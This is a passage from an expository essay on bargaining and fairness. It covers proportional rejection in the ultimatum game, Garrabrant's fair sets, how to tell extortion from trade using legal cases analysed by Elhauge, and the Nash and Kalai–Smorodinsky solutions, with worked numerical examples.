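However, it also makes each party indifferent to what the other gets. B receives 12 whether it thinks A deserves 11 or nothing, so a slightly spiteful B could leave A with nothing without losing anything itself. The "pirates" of the previous section exploit the same weakness in a responder who accepts at exactly the ceiling. Another reader pointed out that B could use its view of fairness as a threat, by offering to judge A more generously in return for a concession. Armstrong agreed, but replied that every system has this problem. Even if a coin toss made one party dictator,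 each could promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promised the same.

The reply to the indifference objection was to bring back Yudkowsky's penalty, which can be tiny. One commenter combined the two proposals by replacing the list with a curve showing, for each payoff a party might get, the most it will let the other party have. Yudkowsky's proposal requires the curve to rise, so that whoever pushes a party further below its fair share also gets less. Armstrong's rule is the special case of a flat curve. The parties settle where their curves cross, and they waste less when the curves are flatter. The commenter who invented the pirates called the penalty "training wheels". Agents could reduce it almost to zero if they could fully read and trust each other's decision procedures, but they would need a larger penalty if they had less trust.

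### Garrabrant's fair sets

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues formalized the idea in *Cooperative Oracles*. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player does not feel exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure keeps the outcomes that are in every player's fair set, then picks one that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no other outcome they all accept is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.

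The procedure works only if the fair sets overlap, and arbitrary sets might not. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, each player has at least one acceptable response, meaning one that would leave it unexploited by its own standard. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable. And if a response remains acceptable as the others' behaviour approaches a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit.

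These conditions allow a proof by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any outcome, combining each player's acceptable responses to what the others are doing gives a set of new outcomes. The theorem guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to its own set. In that outcome every player is already responding acceptably to the others, so it lies in every fair set. Selecting the jointly acceptable outcomes that are best for one player, then the best of those for the next player, and so on, gives a Pareto-optimal one. This method favours whoever comes first, but it shows that a suitable outcome exists.

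Garrabrant's examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. A follow-up post, *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, gives their payoffs as 2q − p and 2p − q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so both get 1 if both fully cooperate and 0 if both defect. If each feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the only outcomes both accept are those with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

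In the example from the previous section, each player claims 1.1 and allows the other 0.8 because it thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Since the players are in the same position and apply the same penalty of 0.1 per unit of shortfall, both get a payoff u that satisfies

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u)

This gives 0.9u = 0.69, so u is about 0.767. Each player cooperates about 77% of the time, and together they lose 0.47 of the 2 units that full cooperation would bring. The disagreement itself causes most of the loss, because they would get only 0.8 each even without a penalty.

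Sincere players lose more when the penalty is steeper. If each unit of shortfall lowered the other player's maximum by 0.5, both would get only 0.5. Above a slope of about 0.73, the example breaks Garrabrant's condition, because a player would feel exploited even when both defect and would have no acceptable response to a partner who never cooperates. But a shallow penalty does little to protect the player who uses it. At a slope of 0.1, a player's fair set includes an outcome where it gets 0, the same as with no deal, while the other player gets 0.69. The policy is still unexploitable in the sense used here, because the other player could have had 0.8 and so has not profited. Yudkowsky's advice to stop when the terms become too lopsided would exclude such outcomes.

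Garrabrant also considers a player that always cooperates and thinks any outcome in which it does so is fair. If its partner is willing to cooperate at most 90% of the time, every probability of the partner cooperating from 0 to 90% is acceptable to both and Pareto optimal. The generous player's payoff could be anything from −1 to 0.8, and the procedure does not determine which.

The follow-up post adds a spectator who cannot act but wants both players to do badly. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, because whatever helps the players hurts the spectator, so the procedure could select mutual defection even for two players who only want equal treatment. Garrabrant proposes ignoring the preferences of anyone the players' decisions do not refer to.

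In the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant wrote that fair sets are appealing because each player only has to specify what is fair to itself, whereas standard theories of cooperation look for a fair division that suits the whole group. Garrabrant added that the question of how a player should specify this was "still wide open".

### What a sincere disagreement costs

Suppose two parties can share a surplus of 1, and each claims a share a > 1/2. Each is willing to let the other have 1 − a, so under Armstrong's rule both get 1 − a and together they lose 2a − 1. If one claims a and the other b, together they lose a + b − 1, the amount by which their claims exceed the surplus.

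If the car buyer and seller disagree by $10 about the fair price, they together claim $10 more than their surplus, so Armstrong's rule would cost them $10 in total. If the seller instead decides at random whether to accept the buyer's offer, the two lose about $20 in total on average, because a rejection eliminates both parties' gains.

The table shows the costs for a surplus of $10 when both sides make the same claim. In the lottery columns, the demander proposes what it thinks is fair, and the responder accepts with a probability at the ceiling. The demander's average payoff is then the same as under Armstrong's rule.

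| Each side claims | Each gets under Armstrong's rule | Lost under Armstrong's rule | Responder averages with a lottery | Lost on average with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $5.10 | $4.90 | $0.20 | $4.71 | $0.39 |
| $5.50 | $4.50 | $1.00 | $3.68 | $1.82 |
| $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.67 | $3.33 |
| $7.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $0.83 | $6.67 |
| $9.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 | $0.11 | $8.89 |

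Small disagreements waste little of the $10 under either method, whereas a fixed threshold would lose all of it in every row but the first. Large disagreements waste much of the surplus under both methods. When both sides claim three-quarters, Armstrong's rule wastes half the surplus and the lottery wastes two-thirds.

Exaggeration does not pay, at least against someone whose idea of fairness stays put. With a penalty of slope s, a party that claims a against a party that claims b gets

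(1 − b − sa)/(1 − s)

as long as the claims add up to at least 1 and both payoffs stay above zero. Take a slope of 0.1 and an honest partner who claims $5. A party that also claims $5 gets $5, but it gets $4.89 if it claims $6 and $4.56 if it claims $9. The honest partner suffers much more, getting $3.89 and $0.56 respectively. Exaggerating is unprofitable, but an honest partner has no protection from someone who exaggerates anyway.

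The penalty also gives people a weak incentive to moderate their claims once exaggeration is common. If everyone claims $7.50, each gets about $1.94 with a slope of 0.1, and someone who switches to an honest $5 gets $2.22. Without a penalty, switching would gain nothing. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky worried that a few people who accept unfair terms could tempt everyone else to inflate their claims, which would destroy much of the value whenever two people with inflated claims bargained. The penalty has to be steep enough to make inflating claims unattractive from the start.

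Splitting whatever is left over would reduce the waste, but it rewards exaggeration. Two parties who each claim $6 would get $4 each under Armstrong's rule, then split the remaining $2, for a total of $5 each. But a party that claims $6 against an honest $5 would get $5 plus half of the leftover dollar, or $5.50. One commenter suggested giving the leftovers to a third party instead. This keeps the incentives intact only if the third party can't secretly pass some of the money back, and it doesn't work when everyone has to be part of the deal.

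The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is looking for more general ways to reduce such losses. Its April 2026 research agenda concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties do not have to agree on what is fair, but they may still fail to adopt such a change, for example because one of them has already made a commitment that rules it out. The change must also not make failure more attractive to an exaggerator, because the responder would then have to reject more often.

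### Revising an idea of fairness

The waste disappears if the parties come to agree about what is fair. The children in Yudkowsky's novel keep playing the jellychip game and reject fewer offers as their ideas of fairness converge. But an agent that changes its mind merely because the other side insists is easy to exploit.

A demander who faces proportional rejection can do better only by raising F, the responder's idea of the demander's fair share. Suppose the parties divide a fresh $10 in each round, and the responder starts out thinking that $5 is fair but moves a tenth of the way towards the demand after every rejection. A demander who always asks for $9 averages $5 in the first round, $5.40 in the round after its first rejection and $5.76 in the round after its second. These averages already account for the chance of rejection in each round, so the demander gains by persisting.

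The responder could instead agree to lower its claim only when the other side does. Two sincere parties who each claim $6 would then come down to $5 together and lose nothing. But if one party opens with a claim of $9 against an honest claim of $5, equal concessions lead to a settlement of $7 to $3, as in ordinary haggling. Armstrong had noticed that parties might bargain over moving their ideas of fairness towards the middle, and that this would make blackmail possible again.

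Some commenters on the post thought that any agent that adapts its idea of fairness to other agents is exploitable. Another disagreed, describing an agent that keeps its default standard unless it meets someone it can exploit, and then changes it only in its own favour. Such an agent is safe from exploitation, but it will never settle a sincere disagreement by giving way.

Experiments with learning programs show both the benefit and the danger of flexibility. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained programs separately and then paired them. In one game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the larger total, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, so either can reasonably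 be considered fair. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained programs usually cooperated. In games with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse when they had the same idea of fairness and much worse when they had different ones. In a more complex game, programs sometimes punished a partner with a different idea of fairness as if it had cheated.

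Stastny and colleagues then gave programs a set of acceptable principles instead of a single one. If such a program detects that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again at random from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that it classifies as cheating. Coordination failed only when the two programs had no principle in common. But a program that accepts two principles will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. If that principle favours Stravinsky, the flexible player gets 2 instead of 4. This is still better than nothing, so flexibility helps against a partner who is already stubborn, but it gives future partners a reason to be stubborn.

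An agent can limit this loss by accepting only impartial principles, which would give the same verdict if the players swapped places. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial principle would favour (1, 11), so a flexible agent need not consider it, however sincerely its partner prefers it. A stubborn partner can then push the agent no further than the least favourable principle the agent accepts.

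*Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) models a case in which room to retreat makes a negotiator stronger. Two players state claims and then choose how likely they are to break off talks if the other issues an ultimatum. The player who chose the lower probability proposes a compromise, and the other either accepts it or insists on its own claim and risks getting nothing. If players can't revise their claims, they reach the division proposed by John Nash, and if they can revise freely, they reach the one proposed by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Between these extremes, a player with more freedom to retreat from its claim gets a better deal. However, these claims are opening bids rather than beliefs about fairness, and fixed rules determine how far each player can retreat, whereas no such rules apply to a demander who can change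 the responder's beliefs by holding out.

An agent can revise its idea of fairness more safely in response to evidence that the other side does not control than in response to the other side's refusals. A car seller might raise the price after finding a receipt for the new tyres, and the buyer might accept the higher price after checking the receipt, but neither should change their price just because the other has refused again. An agent can also learn from deals between other people, because one person who makes exaggerated claims has little effect on what a large population considers fair. This does not protect the agent if the whole population's claims have become inflated.

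## Does the rule work without knowing what counts as a threat?

In the ultimatum game and the car sale, a failed deal leaves both parties where they would have been if they had never met. In extortion, however, a refusal leaves the victim worse off than if the demander had stayed away. To replace threat classification, proportional rejection must also produce sensible responses to extortion, without the responder first having to determine whether the proposal is a threat.

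Suppose a man walks into a shop with a match and demands $10. If the shopkeeper refuses, he will burn stock worth $100, at a cost to himself of $5 in fuel and trouble. Had he stayed away, he would have gained and lost nothing. If the shopkeeper takes this as his fair payoff, F is 0, U is 10 and D is −5, and the ceiling on her probability of paying is

(0 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 5/15

She should pay slightly less than a third of the time. The man then loses a little on average, so he would have done better to stay at home.

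Now suppose she starts counting from the moment he stands there with the match. If they reach no deal, he loses $5 and she loses $100. If she pays, they lose nothing in total, so agreement saves them $105. An equal split makes each of them $52.50 better off than no deal, which leaves the man with $47.50. He is asking for only $10, so by this standard he is being generous and she should always pay.

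The two calculations differ only in the starting point for the fair share. The rule was supposed to avoid the argument about baselines, but choosing the disagreement point raises the same argument. Counting from the match also perversely makes the man's fair share grow with the damage he can do. If the stock were worth $1,000, an equal split would entitle him to $497.50. When she counts from his staying away, the ceiling remains one in three whatever the stock is worth.

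Bargaining theorists have the same two starting points. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) is about agents who settle on a compromise without communicating, so it is unclear what would have happened without the compromise. One possibility is the equilibrium in which each agent does what is best for itself given what the others do. Another is the threat point, which John Nash analysed in 1953, where each agent chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. In the shop, the man stays away in the equilibrium and burns the stock at the threat point. The paper leaves the choice open, but shows that bargaining from the threat point can lead to outcomes worse than an equilibrium, such as the shopkeeper handing over $47.50.

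### The payoff without the demand

The rule can handle the arsonist if the responder separates two outcomes that are the same in ordinary trade. The responder calculates the fair share from the no-demand outcome, which is what would have happened if neither party had demanded anything. D depends on what will actually happen after a refusal. In the car sale, the seller keeps the car in both cases. In the shop, the arsonist stays away if there is no demand and burns the stock if the responder refuses.

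The responder finds F by taking the demander's no-demand payoff and adding a fair share of the two parties' total gain from agreeing. The car buyer and seller gain $3,000 in total. The shopkeeper and the arsonist gain nothing in total because handing over $10 only moves money between them, so the arsonist's fair payoff is 0.

This requires less than a moral definition of threats does, because the shopkeeper has to predict what the man would have done but doesn't have to decide what rights she has against him. The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge wants courts to ask much the same question about contracts that people sign under pressure. *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2015) calls a threat contrived if the person making it would not have taken the threatened action had it been impossible to make a threat. Otherwise it is an uncontrived warning. In a New Jersey case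 from 1959, a divorcing couple wanted to get out of buying a house on a new development. They told the builder that they would otherwise complete the purchase and resell to someone chosen to lower the value of his neighbouring land. They had a legal right to sell to whomever they liked, but the court held that such a threat was wrongful. On Elhauge's reading it was contrived, because a couple unable to threaten the builder would have sold to whoever paid most.

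Elhauge also gives a reason to prefer the no-demand outcome to the match as a starting point. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar would let courts enforce a changed contract if the threat behind it was credible. This resembles counting from the match, since once the man is certain to burn the stock, both he and the shopkeeper prefer a deal. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the published version of the article, objects that this takes the threat as given, although people make fewer threats when threats gain them nothing. The parties also don't need a contrived threat to reach a change that raises their combined payoff, because a demander who would gain more from it than the other party would lose can buy the other's consent. In the formula, a threat's credibility matters for D, and whether it is contrived matters for F.

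One of Elhauge's cases shows how much depends on the prediction. A group of fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents a salmon. In Alaska, where the company could not replace them in time, they threatened to stop work unless it raised the $50 to $100. The company agreed, but in 1902 an American court refused to enforce the new terms. Leaving aside the pay per fish and the cost of getting home, a fisherman's no-demand payoff was $50 and his payoff after a refusal was nothing, so the ceiling for his $100 demand is one-half.

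Elhauge then changes one fact by supposing that another firm had offered the fishermen $90. They would now take that offer if they couldn't ask the company for more, and also if the company refused their demand. If a fisherman's work is worth at least $110 to the company, an equal split of the gain from keeping him gives him at least $100, so the company should always agree. The company hears the same demand in both versions, but the correct probability of accepting it is either a half or one, depending on an outside offer that the company may not know about.

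The facts of the real case are also in dispute. The fishermen said the company had given them defective nets. The court found the nets were fine, but Elhauge notes that some scholars think otherwise. If the nets were as bad as the men said, they might have stopped work anyway. A prediction is easier to agree on than a theory of rights, but the parties can still argue over it, and one of them usually knows more than the other.

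The no-demand outcome also doesn't settle how to divide a real gain. In an example from an official summary of American contract law, a supplier has promised metal castings at 50 cents each, but the price of metal rises. Rivals charge 55 cents and would take several months to deliver. The supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents. Elhauge argues that a warning about 55 cents could be uncontrived, but that the demand for 75 is contrived because a smaller increase would have been enough. "Fair" here means the lowest price at which the supplier would deliver, which gives the supplier none of the gain from carrying on. An equal split could instead make 75 cents the fair price. If the delay would cost the buyer 40 cents a casting, the buyer would pay up to 95 cents and the supplier would accept anything above 55, so the midpoint is 75.

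### Cheap and expensive threats

Where the demander would otherwise have gained nothing and the payment only moves money, the formula becomes very simple. If carrying out the threat costs the demander c and the demand is x, the ceiling is

c/(c + x)

The table shows the result of applying this to the $10 demand and the $100 of stock, alongside an equal split that uses the match as its baseline.

| Cost to the man of burning the stock | Ceiling, counting from his staying away | His "fair" payoff, counting from the match | Response to his $10 demand, counting from the match |
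|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 83% | $25.00 | always pay |
| $20 | 67% | $40.00 | always pay |
| $10 | 50% | $45.00 | always pay |
| $5 | 33% | $47.50 | always pay |
| $1 | 9% | $49.50 | always pay |
| $0 | 0% | $50.00 | always pay |

In the bottom row, the victim always refuses under the rule. A blackmailer who can publish a photograph at no cost loses nothing when the victim says no, so any chance of payment makes the demand worth trying. The familiar policy of never giving in is therefore a limiting case of the rule and needs no separate principle. But the choice of starting point also matters most here, since counting from the match still leads the victim to pay every time.

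Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, observes that carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. The shopkeeper has to account for this when she estimates D. If the man would lose his nerve and go home, he loses nothing when she refuses, so D is 0 and she should never pay. If he would burn the stock half the time, D is −2.50 and the ceiling is 20%. A ceiling of one-third is safe only if he is certain to burn the stock.

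Following the rule at the ceiling against such a man costs the shopkeeper an average of $70 per demand, whereas paying would cost her $10. She can reduce this loss by making it more expensive for him to carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example with Alice and Bob in which every figure is a hundred times larger than in the arson, so Bob's ceiling is also one-third. Bob then gets a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after an attack, attacking costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. His ceiling rises to 71%, and his average loss when she threatens him anyway falls from about $7,000 to about $3,900.

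Another way to reduce the loss is to change what the demander threatens. The ceiling does not depend on how much the threatened act hurts the responder, so it would be the same for a harmless act that is just as bad for the demander. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents respond to a harmless threat as they would to the original in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money, so she can threaten that instead. If Bob's departure is worth $300 to her, the ceiling is 25% for either threat, but Bob loses nothing if she burns the money.

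Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, on 101 scenarios. A three-step procedure responded to the harmless threats about as accurately as a specially trained model did, and procedures of this kind had the fewest side effects. First, a model decides whether the text contains one of these harmless threats. If it does, the model translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for and then responds to that. The side effects are small because all other text goes through unchanged. The researchers define a threat as a harmful act that the demander would otherwise have no interest in, so their best method begins with the kind of classifier that proportional rejection was meant to make unnecessary.

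### When the responder is in the wrong

A prediction of what would have happened is the wrong starting point if that outcome is unjust. *extortion and trade negotiations* points out that extortion has nothing to do with fairness, and that you can extort somebody into acting fairly.

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $500 deposit for no good reason. The tenant threatens to spend a day, which she values at $20, writing to everyone who might rent from him unless he returns it. If she made no demand, he would keep the money. If he uses that outcome as the baseline, he sets her fair payoff at $0 and caps his probability of returning the deposit at 20/520, or about 4%. He therefore almost always refuses to return money that belongs to her, and under the rule this counts as resisting exploitation.

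The natural fix is to count the deposit as a debt. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an online essay on how agents should respond when others wrong them, develops this idea. It proposes measuring a wrong by the gap between how someone was treated and what fairness required, and having the wrongdoer make up the difference. For example, someone who can make $100,000 at a cost of $20,000 to another person should repay the $20,000 and then share the remaining $80,000 equally. If the landlord owes the tenant $500, her fair payoff is $500 and he should always pay.

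But not every loss creates a debt. If Alice dislikes Bob's haircut, he doesn't owe her compensation, and she doesn't owe him any if she likes it. The essay therefore gives people boundaries within which they can make their own decisions without owing anyone anything. A reader asked about a business that earns the $100,000 by serving customers better, while a competitor loses $20,000. The reader thought the business owed nothing, and the author did not want to change how competition works where it produces good results. These answers are sensible, but they depend on who has a right to what. The shopkeeper didn't need to consider rights because nobody disputed that she owned the stock.

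### Lenders, boulders and taxes

The rule's advocates have faced several cases in which refusing a demand looks foolish. They usually explain why the case is not really a threat, and the source of those explanations is worth checking.

A mortgage lender tells a borrower to pay $10,000 in arrears or lose the house. Suppose that repossession would recover $8,000 of this for the lender, after costs, and would cost the borrower $40,000. The advocates reply that this is no threat, because repossession is in the lender's interest whether or not the prospect of it would make the borrower pay. They are using the strategic definition, under which a threat is something a person plans only because of the response they expect, and it gives the right answer here. Repossession is both the no-demand outcome and the outcome of refusal, and it leaves the two $32,000 worse off in total than payment does. An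 equal split of that saving would leave the lender with $24,000, which is more than the $10,000 demanded, so the borrower should always pay. A borrower who assumed that the lender would otherwise forget the debt would set F at 0 and D at $8,000. No probability of refusal could then deter the lender, and the borrower would lose the house without gaining anything.

One could object that lenders insist on the right to repossess largely because it makes people pay. But the borrower accepted that term in return for the loan, so if one goes back to the signing, the arrangement was an ordinary trade. Whether repossession counts as a threat therefore depends on how far back one looks, and the same problem arises in the next case.

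A driver should obviously swerve if a boulder rolls towards her car, even though some advocates advise refusing any demand when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. They reply that nobody sent the boulder and that swerving won't bring more boulders, so there is nothing to deter. This reply again uses the strategic definition, applied to a case with no strategist. The driver must know that the boulder is natural before she can decide whether the rule applies.

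The driver may not be able to tell whether a boulder fell naturally or was rolled by someone who wants the road to himself. Suppose that she loses 1 by swerving and 100 by crashing, and that he loses 1 by rolling a boulder, whether or not she swerves, and gains 6 if she does. To make rolling boulders unprofitable, she must swerve less than one time in six. If she can't tell the boulders apart, she must then also drive into five-sixths of the natural ones, losing about 83.5 on average for each natural boulder. She loses less by always swerving, unless people would then roll more than about 82 boulders for every natural one. So she should usually swerve, and anyone who can make a boulder look natural can take advantage of this.

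The other party may instead turn itself into a boulder. A driver can throw away the steering wheel, and the arsonist can teach himself to enjoy fires. Suppose burning the stock now gives him $10 worth of pleasure, which leaves him $5 ahead. He would then burn it even if he couldn't make a demand. Measured from that outcome, an equal split entitles him to $52.50, so the shopkeeper should always pay the $10 he demands. With his old tastes, she should pay with a probability of at most one-third. The advocates reply that an agent who changes itself because it expects others to give way is making a threat, whatever it wants afterwards. This applies the strategic definition again, to the earlier decision to change. The shopkeeper should therefore pay a man who has always loved fires and usually refuse one who learned to love them in order to profit, but both will tell her they have always loved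 fires.

Courts have the same problem with anger. Elhauge notes that people can work themselves into a rage, or build a reputation for rage, so that others will believe their threats. In contract cases, courts therefore look for an objective reason or a concrete benefit behind the threatened action, and mostly ignore feelings. This deters people from manufacturing anger, but it also penalises some who were really furious and would have taken the action anyway.

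A company may also send a subordinate who has no power to negotiate. Suppose a customer is owed a $50 refund, and a service agent can offer only $20. The agent keeps the same job and wages in every case, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for the agent's payoffs. The usual reply is that the real demander is whoever set the limit. If losing the customer would cost the company $60, the company's payoffs are F = −50, U = −20 and D = −60, and the customer should accept less than a quarter of the time. This reply depends mostly on identifying who is bargaining. The strategic definition is needed only if the company might have a reason for the limit other than getting customers to accept less.

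The strategic definition helps least with taxes. A state prosecutes people for not paying largely so that people will pay, and without a tax there would be nothing to prosecute. Suppose it asks someone for $10,000 and a prosecution would cost it $20,000. If he takes a world in which the state demands nothing from him as the baseline, his probability of paying is capped at two-thirds, so he would evade his taxes one year in three. This would probably fail even to make the demand unprofitable. If each prosecution frightens other people into paying an extra $30,000, the state nets $10,000 when he refuses, the same as when he pays.

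Some advocates accept part of this conclusion. They expect more rational agents to ignore punishments that exist only to deter, and a well-designed government to impose only penalties it had reason to impose anyway. Others reply that taxes are not clearly unfair, since most people want everyone to pay for a government that works. This reply relies on the fair share instead of the strategic definition, and it also needs its own starting point. If 1,000 citizens each pay $10 for services worth $30 to each of them, each is $20 better off than with no taxes at all. But if the other 999 will pay regardless, the last citizen's $10 buys him only 3 cents' worth of extra services. Elhauge avoids the question by setting aside cases in which the government may compel people without their agreement, but a tax resister disputes its right to do so.

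Proportional rejection raises a similar difficulty. A responder sometimes turns down $4 of $10 only because of the effect her policy has on demanders, so the policy is a threat by the strategic definition. A demander who applied the no-demand test to it might reason that the responder would have accepted $1 without the policy. Her fair payoff would then be $1, and her insistence on $5 would be the unfair demand. Suppose the demander offers $1 whenever it refuses her $5. She accepts the $1 about five times in nine, so she averages about 56 cents from those refusals. The demander could then give her the $5 at most one time in ten if she is to average no more than $1 overall. The test avoids this result only if the no-demand outcome is one in which neither party insists on anything, which in the ultimatum game means no deal and nothing for either. An agent that ignored everything the strategic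 definition counts as a threat would also have to ignore other people's proportional rejection.

### How much a mistake costs

An agent will get some of these judgements wrong, but an error in the fair share moves the ceiling only by the size of the error divided by U − D. In the $10 ultimatum game, a responder who thinks the demander deserves $5.50 instead of $5 accepts a $4 offer 92% of the time instead of 83%, and the demander averages $5.50 instead of $5. If the shopkeeper puts the arsonist's fair payoff at $1 instead of 0, her ceiling rises from 33% to 40% and he averages a profit of $1.

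The wrong starting point makes her give in every time instead of 33% of the time. He now makes $10 a visit, and he can raise his demand to $47.50 without her ever refusing. The opposite mistake can be as bad. If the fishermen really have an offer of $90 and the company thinks they are making it up, it refuses half the time and loses its crew when it does. The fishermen get only $10 less than they asked for, and the refusal deters nobody, since they would have left anyway.

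An agent that is unsure about a fair share can use its best estimate and expect to be slightly wrong, but this doesn't work for starting points. Suppose the company thinks the offer is equally likely to be real or invented, so it agrees to the demand 75% of the time, halfway between 50% and 100%. A crew with no other offer then averages $75 by making the demand, compared with $50 for keeping quiet, so every crew will make it. The company has to choose between agreeing less than half the time, which loses some crews with real offers, and always agreeing, which means paying everyone $100. If a fisherman's work is worth $200 to the company, agreeing just under half the time is better only if fewer than half of the crews have real offers.

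Courts that enforce or cancel contracts face a similar choice, but less often because the law ignores small harms. Victims can cancel most contracts signed under pressure only if they had no reasonable alternative. Elhauge interprets this to mean that the threatened action would have left them significantly worse off. As a result, courts mistakenly punish fewer honest warnings, but people get away with small contrived threats.

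The rule still softens the effect of a wrong classification. If a responder who refuses all threats and accepts all offers reclassifies a threat as an offer, it goes from never giving in to always giving in, while the shopkeeper goes from giving in one-third of the time to always. How much this helps depends on how much the demander would lose by carrying out the threat. In the earlier game of Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, the responder swerves 97% of the time for a driver who is trying to bully it and always for a runaway truck, so it can almost ignore the difference. When the demander would lose only a tenth of what it asks for, the responder should give in less than 10% of the time if the threat is contrived and perhaps always if it is not. The rule is therefore least able to replace a classifier when the demander would lose little by carrying out the threat, which is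 also when the demander might plausibly have carried it out anyway.

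## Can bargaining theory say what the fair share is?

Two parties who agree on a starting point still have to divide what they gain by making a deal. The examples so far have mostly split the gain in half, which makes sense when the gain is money and a dollar means the same to both parties. Without money, it's hard to say what half would be. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter their belongings. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on their utility scales, but the units of those scales are arbitrary. If Bill's unit were three times as large, the same trade would be worth 4 to Bill and 5 to Jack.

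People also have different claims on the gain. One business partner may have worked nine times as many hours as the other, one may be poor and the other rich, or one may be in a weak bargaining position that is somebody else's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a traveller who has to sell her phone because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. She would accept as little as $100, and the only buyer she can find in time would pay at most $200, so an equal split of the gain sets the price at $150. With more time, she might have sold the phone for $1,000.

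A bargaining solution leaves all of this out unless it affects the payoffs. It is a formula that uses only the disagreement point and the payoffs the parties could reach together, so it gives the same answer whether the traveller lost her belongings to a burglar or at a casino. Economists call this property welfarism.

### Three formulas

Call the parties' payoffs a and b, and their payoffs at the disagreement point a₀ and b₀. The equal-gain solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai developed in the 1970s, gives both parties the same improvement over no deal and makes it as large as possible:

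a − a₀ = b − b₀

Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two gains:

(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on the best each party could hope for. Let a\* be the most A could get without leaving B worse off than with no deal, and define b\* in the same way. Each party then gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the fraction is as large as possible:

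(a − a₀)/(a\* − a₀) = (b − b₀)/(b\* − b₀)

Suppose A can get at most 10 and B at most 6. B can have its full 6 as long as A takes no more than 4. Beyond that, B loses one unit for each extra unit A takes, until A has 10 and B has nothing. If they don't agree, both get 0.

The equal-gain solution is (5, 5), with A's payoff first. Nash's solution is also (5, 5), because 5 × 5 is the largest product available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75, so each gets 62.5% of their maximum possible payoff.

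The choice of formula affects how often a responder rejects. If A demands 8, B accepts slightly less than 62.5% of the time if it thinks A's fair share is 5, and slightly less than 78% of the time if it thinks A's fair share is 6.25. The parties may sincerely prefer different formulas. If A proposes its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 6.25 but B thinks A's fair share is the Nash solution's 5, B accepts just under 80% of the time, and together they lose about 2 of the 10 units on average.

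### What each formula assumes

Economists defend these formulas by deriving them from axioms, which are general conditions that a good solution should meet. All three solutions satisfy two basic axioms. They never select an outcome if another would be better for both parties, and they are symmetric, so parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. Each solution also satisfies two of the three further axioms in the table.

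| Solution | Scale invariance: changing a party's unit of utility changes nothing | Independence: removing outcomes that the solution did not select changes nothing | Monotonicity: a party whose options improve never gets less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |

Nash proved that no other formula satisfies both basic axioms together with scale invariance and independence. The example shows how the proof works. In a larger problem where B can also get more than 6, the parties can divide 10 units however they like. Their positions are then interchangeable, so the basic axioms lead to (5, 5). Removing every outcome that gives B more than 6 leaves (5, 5) available, so by independence it is still the solution.

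The general proof first rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such an outcome and (1, 1) would have a larger product. The problem therefore fits inside a symmetric one whose solution is (1, 1), and by independence (1, 1) is also the solution of the smaller problem.

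Independence is the axiom that Nash's critics reject. In the example, B has lost every outcome that would have given it more than 6, yet its share stays the same. Nash defends the axiom by arguing that two rational people who would settle on an outcome anyway should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. A might reply that B's claim to half depended partly on the outcomes it lost.

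Nash's solution can also leave a party with less when its options improve. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 20) to (15, 15) and then to (20, 0), with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Nash's solution is (15, 15). New opportunities then expand the frontier, which now runs straight from (0, 20) to (20, 14) and then down to (20, 0). Whatever A gets, B can now have at least as much as before and usually more, but Nash's solution moves to (20, 14), which gives B one unit less. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both parties' payoffs rise from 15 to about 15.4.

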